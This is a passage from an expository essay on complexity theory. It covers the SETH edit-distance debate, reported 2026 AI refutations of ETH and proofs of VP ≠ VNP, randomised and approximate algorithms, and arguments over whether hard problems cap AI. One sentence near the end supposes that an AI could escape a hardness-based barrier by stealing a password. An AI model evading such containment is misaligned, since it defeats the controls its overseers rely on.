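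Backurs and Indyk (2015), in *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time*, applied this idea to a problem that arises in biology and spell-checking. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Turning "salt" into "slate", for example, takes three edits. The usual method fills a table with a row for each letter of the first string and a column for each letter of the second. Each cell holds the edit distance between the beginnings of the two strings up to that point, which a program can compute from three neighbouring cells. Two strings of n letters therefore take about n² steps. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, so comparing two of them exhaustively would fill about 9 × 10¹⁸ cells, which R&D World estimates would take 1,000 years.

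Backurs and Indyk proved that a method taking n^(2−δ) steps, for any fixed δ above 0, could be used to solve formulas with N variables and M clauses in M^c · 2^((1−ε)N) steps, for some constants c and ε above 0. This would refute SETH, so their lower bound is conditional on SETH being true.

A Boston Globe headline, "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution that Doesn't Exist," left out the condition that SETH is true. In early 2016 Moshe Vardi, the editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, objected to the headline and to the paper's title, "Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)". Vardi thought the title implied that nobody should expect SETH to be false, although SETH is a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP and the only evidence for it was that nobody had found a fast enough algorithm. Most progress in the previous 40 years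 had come from new algorithms, and Vardi would have bet on more of them rather than on better lower bounds.

Indyk replied in The Geomblog's *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016). He agreed that the headline left "a lot to be desired", but pointed out that the paper stated its assumption in the title, the abstract, the introduction and the main text. His best guess was that SETH was true, and most people he had discussed it with agreed, though he said this opinion was far from universal. He also defended the method because failed attempts to prove conditional lower bounds had led researchers to faster algorithms.

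The theorem was stated correctly and has not changed. Vardi complained that people were too confident in its assumption, and he turned out to be right.

### The refutation of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic announced its own refutation a few hours later. Both models had reached their proofs on 16 October. OpenAI checked its proof in Lean a day later, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Lean version establishes a slightly weaker running time than the written one, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes, but it still refutes the hypothesis.

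OpenAI's algorithm counts a formula's satisfying assignments, which also shows whether there are any. Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. Counting would be easier if the variables fell into separate groups that shared no clauses. With two groups of 50 variables, one could count the solutions for each group and multiply the results, trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split this way, because clauses connect the variables however they are grouped. The algorithm therefore changes the formula gradually until it does split, then works back to the original.

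Dias and Lima's example has two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z". Each clause scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying the two scores and adding up the products over all eight assignments gives 5, the number of solutions. The formula 1 − (1 − u)(1 − z) extends the second clause's score to the case where y is replaced by a mixture u. Replacing y in that clause with u = (1 − T)·y + T·z, where T is a number one can choose, changes the total to 5 − 2T.

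When T = 1, the second clause is "z or z" and no longer involves y. The formula splits into "x or y", which has three solutions, and "z", which has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total changes at a rate of −2 per unit of T, so going back to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count for the original formula.

For a large formula, the total is a longer polynomial in T, so the algorithm needs its value and several of its rates of change at a number of splitting points. No choice of T cuts every link in a hard formula, so the algorithm lets clauses in one group depend on a few summaries of another group, such as how many of its variables are true, and goes through every combination of the summary values. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries, and using fewer splitting points means computing more rates of change, which takes a lot of time. The proof is difficult mostly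 because it has to keep the time for all of these steps far below 2ⁿ at once.

The final running time is 2^(C·n·log log n / √(log n)), where C depends only on the clause length. Because √(log n) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log log n, the exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. The running time is therefore subexponential, meaning it grows more slowly than cⁿ for every fixed c above 1. The algorithm achieves this for every fixed clause length, so it also refutes SETH directly.

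The improvement sets in far too slowly to help anyone solve an actual formula. Even if C were 1, the exponent would not fall to half of n until there were about 10³² variables. OpenAI's paper gives no value for C. Dias and Lima calculated that the general bound beats trying all the assignments only above 10³² variables if C is 2, above 10¹²⁶ if it is 3, and above 10³⁵¹⁷ if it is 10. They also found that the proof of a sharper bound, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, guarantees no gain until the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) concludes that no algorithm of Anthropic's type gains on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. These are all galactic algorithms, and the solvers that engineers use are no faster than before.

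### Which conditional bounds survive

Lower bounds that depend on ETH no longer have proofs, although they may still be true. Theorists soon found that they could repair many of the proofs. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the satisfiability hypothesis (SH), a weaker conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. Under SH, no method solves every formula of length L, with clauses of any size, in 2 to the power L^(1−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because they divide the exponent by only something like √(log n). For large n, that is much less than even n^0.01, so their exponent is still above n^0.99.

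Brunner and colleagues proved that SH has an equivalent version based on 3-SAT and its number of variables, so theorists can reuse old translations. If a translation turns a formula of size s into a problem of size s^b, then SH rules out running times of 2 to the power n^(1/b − ε) for that problem. For problems on networks drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines, the known translations square the size, so b is 2. The table compares the running times that each hypothesis rules out. In the table, "slower than" means any exponent whose ratio to the given one shrinks to zero, and the last column gives examples with exponents just below the limit.

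| Problem | Exponents that ETH excluded | Exponents that SH excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network of n points with three colours so that linked points differ | slower than n | n^0.99 |
| Finding a round trip that visits each point once, in a network without crossings | slower than √n | n^0.49 |
| Choosing one point from each row of a k × k grid so that all chosen points are linked | slower than k log k | k^0.99 |

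The colouring and round-trip bounds weaken only slightly, but the bound for the grid problem weakens more because SH is insensitive to logarithmic factors. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, and the old bound implied that this was essentially optimal. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) reports that the new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to beat k^k in general, and that Stefan Szeider has proposed keeping the old bound as a separate hypothesis.

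Some problems did become easier in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several that gain subexponential algorithms, including the search for a smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. If the chosen points must also be connected to one another, no such algorithm is known. The natural way to write connectedness as a formula needs about n log n variables, and the new method saves only about √(log n) in the exponent, so the extra variables add more to the running time than the method saves.

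SETH is usually stated for each fixed clause length, and in that form it is false. But a fast edit-distance method would solve formulas with clauses of unlimited length in 2^((1−ε)N) steps, up to a power of M, and Brunner and colleagues note that whether this is possible is still open. The new algorithms can handle long clauses only by breaking them into short ones with extra variables, which raises the number of variables to about the length of the formula. That can be far larger than N. So there is still good reason to doubt that anyone will find a much faster exact method for edit distance, though it is less secure than it seemed in 2015.

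### What the experts had believed

Nobody polled complexity theorists about SETH before 2026, at least not in the way Indyk suggested in his reply to Vardi, so the evidence of what they believed is individual statements. Indyk thought most people he spoke to believed it. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. SETH stood for another ten years, so his forecast was reasonable.

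In his slides, Williams wrote "I believe SETH is false" and described this as the minority opinion. He joked that he had no chance of being proved wrong in his lifetime. Proving him wrong would require a proof of SETH, which would also prove P ≠ NP, whereas a single algorithm could prove him right.

After the refutation, AFP interviewed Williams and the two originators of ETH, Impagliazzo and Paturi, who were organising an independent review of both proofs (The Standard, 2026). Williams felt vindicated and Paturi was surprised. Impagliazzo would have much preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thinking and whose hand he could shake. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara thought that around 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV. Brunner and colleagues are less concerned, since most of the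 bounds need only a tiny change in their exponents.

Specialists, including those who knew the problem best, underestimated what algorithms could do. They were wrong about a basic question in the field, whether an exponential lower bound exists. But anyone who had used ETH to predict a program's running time on a formula that could be written down would have made no error.

### Hash tables, linear programming and encryption

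In 1985 Andrew Yao, who later won the Turing Award, made a conjecture about hash tables. A hash table stores each item in a slot that a program calculates from the item. If that slot is occupied, the program tries others in some order until it finds a free one. It later searches for the item in the same way. Inserting and finding items both take longer as the table fills. Computer scientists measure fullness by a number x, which is 100 when 99% of the slots are taken and 1,000 when 99.9% are.

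Yao conjectured that, for tables of a certain kind, trying slots at random is the best strategy, so the worst case takes a number of tries proportional to x. Most computer scientists assumed for 40 years that he was right. Andrew Krapivin, an undergraduate when he began the work, designed a table whose worst case takes a number of tries proportional to only (log x)². For a table that is 99.9% full, x is 1,000 and (log x)² is about 100, before constant factors. Krapivin had never heard of the conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's report, relayed by SoylentNews (2025).

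Yao had also proved that the average search takes at least about log x tries if a table is "greedy", meaning that it puts each new item in the first free slot it finds. Krapivin and his co-authors describe a table that sometimes passes over free slots, and its average search takes a constant number of tries however full the table is. Yao's theorem is still true, but it covers only greedy tables, and people had read it as a limit on all tables.

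Linear programming means maximising a weighted sum, such as a factory's profit, within limits on other weighted sums, such as its use of labour and steel. The allowed choices form a many-sided solid with one dimension per variable, and if a best choice exists, one can be found at a corner. The simplex method, introduced in 1947, moves along edges from corner to corner. It usually takes few steps, but mathematicians have built examples on which standard versions visit exponentially many corners. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first proved to take polynomial time, and Vardi cited it as an example of the clever algorithms he would bet on. The number of arithmetic steps the ellipsoid method takes depends on how many digits the input numbers have. Theorists wanted a strongly polynomial method, whose number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the number of variables and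 constraints alone.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. On the same day it disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a path of polynomially many edges always joins any two corners of a flat-sided solid. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls these the two big open problems in optimisation. The algorithm lowered the known limit on how much computation linear programming needs. The disproof ruled out a popular approach to solving such problems quickly, because on some solids a method that walks along edges needs more than polynomially many steps from a badly placed starting corner, even if it chooses every step perfectly.

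Encryption relies on unproved beliefs of the same type as ETH. In late November the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain, from several reliable sources, that the AI labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography (Freedom Bunker, 2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Without details, outsiders cannot tell whether the gain is as impractical as the new 3-SAT algorithms or large enough to matter soon. Both companies, however, brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

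### What computers provably cannot do

Some limits on computation do not depend on any unproven hypothesis. The best known is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case.

Suppose there were a program H that could always tell correctly whether a given program would stop on a given input. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program as its input and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. If D stops when run on its own text, H's answer must have been no, which is wrong. If D runs forever, H's answer must have been yes, which is also wrong. So H cannot exist.

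This proof assumes only that H is a program, so it holds however fast the machine or good the algorithm, and it applies to AI too. It does not rule out programs that answer correctly in most cases people care about, or that sometimes give no answer. The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed amount of memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle one can find out which, though this could take longer than the age of the universe.

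Limits on running time are much harder to prove, and the largest advance came in November 2026. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the permanent adds up all the products that take one entry from each row and each column, while the determinant subtracts half of those products instead of adding them. If each entry is 1 when a particular worker can do a particular job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

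A 13 × 13 matrix has more than 6 billion such products. The determinant can be found without adding them up, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves it unchanged, and repeated subtractions can turn many of the entries into zeros. This takes about 1,500 arithmetic steps. The method fails for the permanent, which these subtractions can change. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant −2 and permanent 10. Subtracting three times the first row from the second gives rows (1, 2) and (0, −2), which keeps the determinant at −2 but changes the permanent to −2.

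Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent can't be computed in polynomially many steps. This is equivalent to VP ≠ VNP, where VP is the class of polynomials that circuits can compute with polynomially many additions and multiplications, and VNP is a class that contains all of VP as well as the permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs on 23 November 2026, both with Lean versions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written programs checked Anthropic's proof. Only three months earlier, Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* had picked out a new lower bound for the permanent as the result that excited him most. That bound was about n² log log n, which is only slightly more than the number of entries in the matrix, n².

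The theorem covers circuits that add and multiply the entries and produce the permanent exactly for every matrix. It does not cover approximate answers or programs that work on the binary digits of the numbers. Known lower bounds are far weaker for ordinary logic circuits, which do work on binary digits. Almost every function of n bits needs exponentially many gates, because there are many more such functions than small circuits. Yet theorists struggled for half a century to prove that any specific natural function needs even a few gates per input bit. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives the record lower bound as 3.1n gates, and 3.5n in a recent preprint.

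Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes how Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Williams found a better bound in OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper. The paper's argument about checking a list for repeats also implies that ordinary logic circuits for this task need at least n(log n)^a gates, for some fixed a above 0, which OpenAI had not mentioned. The Lean proof doesn't fully cover this step, and a separate preprint on the bound followed on 4 December. The bound is modest, since sorting the list and comparing neighbours takes only slightly more than n log n steps, but it is the first to show that a simple task of this kind needs more than a fixed number of gates per input bit.

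The refutation of ETH also produced a lower bound. Williams had shown in 2010 that a faster test for whether a circuit can output "true" can imply that some problems have no small circuits. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) applies known results of this type to the new 3-SAT algorithm and obtains a problem that needs about n√(log n) gates. The problem belongs to the class E^NP, whose members take exponential time even when answers to NP questions are supplied instantly, so it is far harder than spotting repeats.

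### Where P versus NP stands

Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) illustrates the question with a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found the route in March 2003, and anyone with the data could check its length. Proving that no shorter route existed took the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine and was not finished until May 2004. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method can decide whether there is a route within a given length.

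The results of October and November don't settle whether P equals NP. The new 3-SAT algorithm is subexponential, but its running time is still far above any polynomial. VP ≠ VNP separates two classes of polynomials when calculations are restricted to adding and multiplying, but a program for an NP problem can use other operations. Proving P ≠ NP through circuits would require showing that some problem in NP needs more than polynomially many gates, and n(log n)^a is far below that.

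Even so, Root.cz reports that Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thought that the VP ≠ VNP proofs could bring researchers closer, but that researchers would probably need new approaches. Most theorists expect P ≠ NP, so a proof would confirm their belief about the limits of computation.

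### Whether the errors really run in one direction

Kolmogorov's n² conjecture, Yao's conjecture, ETH and SETH all implied limits on computation that turned out not to exist, as did the assumption behind some of today's encryption. The best known errors in the other direction are the expectation that matrix multiplication would have exponent 2 and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, both disproved in November 2026. Judging by these cases, experts have underestimated computers more often than they overestimated them.

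Part of this difference arises because some errors are harder to expose than others. One algorithm is enough to refute the belief that something cannot be done, but refuting the belief that a faster method exists requires a lower bound, and theorists could seldom prove strong ones. For more than 50 years, anyone who expected an exponent of 2 was very unlikely to be proved wrong, even if the expectation was false. Other mistaken hopes for faster methods may also remain unrefuted, and so be missing from the list of known errors.

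Correct beliefs about limits also attract little attention. Experts expected VP ≠ VNP for 47 years and were right. Hundreds of other hardness conjectures have survived every attempt to disprove them, but nobody has counted how many were made, so nobody can calculate what share failed. AI companies add a further bias by searching the literature for open problems their models can solve and publishing the successes.

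But there is also evidence that pessimism itself slows progress. In Scientific American, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that experts and students spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which can make the reputation self-fulfilling. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard says that belief in a different conjecture, which an OpenAI model refuted, had probably limited people's progress. Krapivin's ignorance of Yao's conjecture fits this explanation, though it is only one case. If Sutherland and Wood are right, unproved limits have lasted partly because few people were trying to break them, so they deserve less trust than their age suggests.

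This gives some support to the claim that experts underestimate computation, but only where the limit is a conjecture, since none of the refuted beliefs was a theorem.

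## Randomised and approximate methods, and whether hard problems limit AI

VP ≠ VNP and, if it is true, P ≠ NP rule out only fast methods that are exactly right for every input. Programmers often need less. They may accept a wrong answer once in a trillion runs, an answer slightly worse than the best, or a method that works only on the inputs they actually meet. Any of these concessions can make an otherwise infeasible calculation routine.

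### Random choices

Quicksort shows how chance can help. It sorts a list by picking an item and comparing the others with it. If the program always picks the first item, it is slowest on a list that is already in order. If it picks items at random, it is fast on average for every list. Some runs will still be slow by chance, but even someone who knows the program cannot prepare a list that makes it consistently slow.

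Random choices can also save work if rare errors are acceptable. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a claimed matrix product. To test whether C is the product of A and B, all n-by-n matrices, his method uses n coin tosses to fill a column r with zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. If C is right, the two columns always agree, so any disagreement proves that C is wrong.

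Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed product C has 51 in place of 50. If the coin flips give r = (0, 1), then B times r is (6, 8) and A times that is (22, 50), while C times r is (22, 51), so the check finds the error. If they give r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the check misses it. Two of the four possible columns, (0, 1) and (1, 1), reveal the error.

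One round catches any error with probability at least one half, whatever the size of the matrices. If C is wrong, the true product minus C has a nonzero entry d in some column j. Suppose every coin except the one for column j has been flipped. In the row containing d, the two sides of the check then differ by some fixed number if the last coin gives 0, and by that number plus d if it gives 1. These differences cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two outcomes reveals the error.

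Each round uses new random bits, so the rounds are independent, and 20 of them miss an error with probability at most about one in a million. After 40 rounds, the probability is at most about one in 1.1 trillion. Each round takes at most 3n² multiplications. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, that is about 50 million per round and 2 billion for 40 rounds, compared with 68.7 billion to recompute the product by the textbook method. The lower bound of 9/4 on the exponent applies to computing a product, not to checking one, which takes time that grows only as n².

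Encryption software tests whether large numbers are prime in a similar way. One round of the Miller–Rabin test detects a non-prime number with probability at least three quarters, so 20 rounds reduce the chance of missing one to at most about one in 1.1 trillion. Gwern points out that, as rounds are added, a cosmic ray soon becomes more likely to cause an error than the test's random choices. These guarantees hold even for the worst input, because the only randomness is in the program's own choices.

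### Counting in a kilobyte

To count exactly how many different people visited a website, a program has to recognise everyone it has already counted. For a billion visitors, identifiers of 8 bytes each fill 8 gigabytes. HyperLogLog, an algorithm that Philippe Flajolet and three colleagues published in 2007, estimates the number using little more than a kilobyte of memory.

The algorithm passes each visitor's identifier through a hash function, a fixed calculation whose output looks like a string of random bits. Half of all such strings start with 1, a quarter with 01 and an eighth with 001, so a string whose first 1 is in position k turns up about once in every 2ᵏ different visitors. If the furthest position seen is 20, there have probably been around a million different visitors. Repeat visits don't change the estimate, because the same identifier always produces the same string.

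A single record of this kind is unreliable, because one unusual string can make the estimate many times too large. HyperLogLog therefore uses the first 11 bits of each string to assign the visitor to one of 2,048 registers, and applies the rule to the remaining bits. Each register stores the latest position among its visitors. The estimate is 0.721 × 2,048² divided by the sum of 2^(−M) over all registers, where M is the value a register holds. If every register held 10, the sum would be 2 and the estimate about 1.5 million. A register with an unusually high value adds almost nothing to the sum, so it has little effect on the estimate.

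Each register needs 5 bits, for a total of 1,280 bytes. The standard error is 1.04 divided by the square root of the number of registers, or 2.3%, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 2.3% of the true value. Halving the error takes four times as many registers. The database Redis uses 16,384 registers of 6 bits, or 12 kilobytes, for an error of 0.81%.

The memory saving requires both randomness and approximation. Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy proved in 1996 that an exact count needs memory proportional to the number of possible items, even if the program may use randomness and sometimes fail. They proved the same for any program that doesn't use randomness and must always come within 10% of the right number.

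### Near-perfect tours

The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. But in 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 points that a laser had to visit on a computer chip, and proved it was the shortest. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. The proof took the equivalent of about 136 years on one machine. For a map of 1,904,711 cities around the world, Gwern reports that by 2007 researchers had a tour within 0.0474% of the optimum. That tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so the best possible tour is at most about 3,600 kilometres shorter.

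We can know this without knowing the shortest tour by solving an easier problem whose answer cannot be longer. Each possible link between two cities gets a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers on the links at each city must add up to 2. The problem is to minimise the total length after multiplying each link's length by its number. Every real tour meets these conditions, with 1 for the links it uses and 0 for the rest, so the minimum is a lower bound on the length of every tour. Linear programming finds this minimum quickly.

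This first bound can be poor. Suppose six cities form two triangles with sides of 1 kilometre, and the facing sides of the triangles are 10 kilometres apart. The easier problem has a solution of length 6, made of two separate loops. But a real tour must cross between the triangles at least twice, so we can add the condition that the numbers on the crossing links total at least 2. The minimum then rises to 24 kilometres, the length of the best tour. On large maps, programs raise the lower bound by finding thousands of such conditions, while other programs shorten the tour by swapping a few links at a time. If the lower bound reaches the tour's length, the tour is optimal. If time runs out first, the gap between them is the most by which the tour could exceed the shortest possible length.

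A figure like 0.0474% applies to one map, and guarantees that hold for every map are much weaker. In 1976 Nicos Christofides gave a polynomial-time method whose tour is never more than 50% longer than the shortest one, provided that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved the guarantee in 2020, but the improvement they proved is only about 10⁻³⁶ of the shortest tour's length. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within 0.8% of the optimum for all distances of this kind. That limit depends on sets of distances that no flat map can have, and for points on a flat plane, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell proved in the 1990s that polynomial-time methods can get within any percentage above zero.

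### Why ordinary cases can be easy

An NP-hardness proof shows how to encode any problem in NP as, for example, a set of distances or a logical formula. The resulting formulas can be as intricate as the original problems, and a fast general method would have to handle all of them. Formulas that describe a delivery schedule or a circuit have much more structure.

Many of the clauses in a planning problem state simple facts, such as that a truck cannot be in two places at noon. Once a solver supposes that the truck is in Leeds at noon, these clauses rule out York, Hull and everywhere else, and each of those facts may settle others, so one guess can fix thousands of variables. Gwern cites a planner by Jussi Rintanen that handled a formula with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses. The number of possible assignments has about six million digits, but the planner found a plan in 14.5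 seconds and never had to take back a guess. That time does not include writing the problem as clauses.

Formulas without any structure can be easy too. The hardest random 3-SAT formulas have about 4.27 clauses per variable, and about half of the formulas at that ratio have a solution. Formulas with far fewer clauses have so many solutions that a sensible search soon finds one, and in formulas with far more, the search reaches a contradiction sooner. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2001 that the simplex method takes an expected polynomial number of steps when the numbers in any input are changed slightly at random. The inputs that make the method slow are isolated, so measured data is unlikely to match one.

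Protein folding, which Naam cites as an exponentially difficult problem, fits this pattern. *AlphaFold*, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well, although theorists have proved simplified versions of the problem NP-hard. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* argues that the problem is "not hard, it's just big", because natural proteins belong to a few thousand families of folds and are nothing like the chains used in the hardness proofs.

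Encryption is the main exception, because its designers choose inputs, such as products of two huge random primes, so that even typical ones are hard. So whether typical cases are easy depends on where they come from, and no theorem shows this either way for real-world tasks as a whole.

### The argument that hard problems cap AI

Gwern reconstructs the case that Naam and Myhrvold make in outline as a chain of premises:

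1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or worse.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except for small inputs.
3. The best agent can therefore handle inputs only slightly larger than its rivals can.
4. Handling slightly larger inputs brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises hold, even the best AI would have small effects. In the argument as Gwern states it, so would many such AIs together.

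In his own version, Naam supposed that designing intelligence might be an n² problem, and wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. On this assumption, doubling the designer's intelligence raises the level it can design by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41, which is roughly 70% of 2. The calculation assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 can build only a mind of intelligence 1, but the team in the example has just built one of intelligence 2. Gwern objects that an AI could also produce an equally intelligent AI at once by copying itself.

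Naam's follow-up post has a better starting point, in which a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. In the simplest case, the difficulty of building a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so a mind of intelligence x can build one of intelligence 2√x. Starting from 1, successive generations reach 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching 4 but never reaching it. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that grows faster than intelligence prevents a runaway.

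But the ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions. If difficulty grows as the power 1.1 of the level instead of the power 2, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 2,048 times the first designer, which is too high to reassure most people. The model also keeps the amount of computing fixed, and Naam acknowledges that it leaves out hardware gains from outside. If effort is intelligence times computing and each generation has twice the computing of the one before, the levels are 2, 4, 8 and so on, even with squared difficulty. We can therefore conclude little from the mathematics until someone measures how difficulty and resources grow, which is the question of diminishing returns to research.

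Myhrvold more modestly expects that people who work on computationally hard problems will always have work. But a proof that no program can do something is not evidence that a person can. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, notes that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as well as computers, and that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to outperform us. Myhrvold mentions that machines have mastered chess and Go, and Gwern replies that Go is a hard problem in the sense Myhrvold relies on. The theorems about Go concern perfect play on boards of unlimited size, whereas a program only needs to play better than people on a 19 × 19 board to win tournaments.

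Premise 1 has the same weakness. Training a neural network to fit its data as well as possible is NP-hard in the worst case, yet AI companies train huge networks all the time because they need only a good fit. Gwern adds that people can often change the task itself. For example, a warehouse can put barcodes on its floor so that its robots can locate themselves without solving most of the vision problem. These replies are strong wherever a good answer is enough, but they don't show which of the tasks that would make an AI powerful are of this kind.

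Against premise 3, Gwern argues that two agents whose running times grow at the same rate can still differ enormously in constant factors and computing power, so one may handle inputs several times larger. That is true if running time grows as a power of the input size. But if a method takes 2ⁿ steps, a million-fold advantage allows only about 20 more items. Faster code and more machines therefore do little about the exponential problems that Naam stresses, and if an AI gets round those, it will be through approximation or by exploiting the problems' structure.

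Premise 4 fails wherever a small edge decides who wins. Someone who wins 55% of games against a rival will win a match of 101 games about 84% of the time, and a match of 1,001 games 99.9% of the time. Gwern cites 2016 ratings that imply the chess program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If no games were drawn, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The objection to premise 5 is that advantages can also compound, as they do for investors. A successful program can also run in many places at once, because copying it takes moments, whereas producing a Go champion takes millions of children and at least 15 years of training.

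However, a small edge does not always bring a large reward, as it can in a match. If a tour is already within 0.0474% of the optimum, no intelligence can save more than that. Gwern suggests that a shipping company could gain a major advantage by removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes, but on such a map less than that remains to be removed. Good approximations undermine the claim that hard problems are out of reach, but they also leave less for a cleverer machine to gain. For such tasks Naam may be right that a superhuman AI would change little, but because existing solutions are already close to optimal, not for the reason he gives.

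Gwern also compares animals. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human about 113 times as many as a cat. Judged by behaviour, each extra neuron seems to have added less ability than the one before, yet humans have transformed the planet. This is a good counterexample to the idea that diminishing returns must have small consequences. It is a weaker guide to AI, because humans also differ from cats in having language and large societies, which a neuron count does not measure.

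Gwern calls the argument from complexity "highly unlikely" to be right, and holds that any one of the objections is enough to defeat it. The argument does fail as a deduction if any of its premises is false. But AI might still have modest effects because data, experiments or institutions hold it back, so the claim that AI will be powerful needs other evidence.

In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams proposes building barriers around AI out of hard problems, as encryption already does against eavesdroppers. Hardness has an agreed mathematical definition, unlike "intelligence". The people who build the barrier choose the inputs, so they can use hard cases even if typical ones are easy. The approach still depends on unproved assumptions, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that some of the encryption now in use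 rests on mistaken ones. An AI could also get around a barrier without solving the hard problem, for example by stealing a password.

### A theorem about learning

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) used a hardness theorem to challenge AI more directly. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they announced a proof that creating human-like or human-level intelligence is computationally intractable. They concluded that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and called such systems "decoys".

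They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program of limited length that picks a behaviour people might show, slightly more often than chance would. "Slightly" means by at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the length of the description of a situation. Her probability of finding such a program only has to meet a bound of the same form.

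The proof relates this task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input to that problem is a source of examples, each a string of n bits labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing, and the problem is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that no polynomial-time method can do this, under standard assumptions slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

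Suppose Dr Ingenia had a polynomial-time learning method. One could feed it the labelled strings as though they were situations and behaviours, run it many times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If a program predicted, say, 60% of the labels correctly, that would rule out the second case, so the first must be true. If the first case were true, the method would by assumption eventually produce a program that beat chance. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, so the learning method cannot exist.

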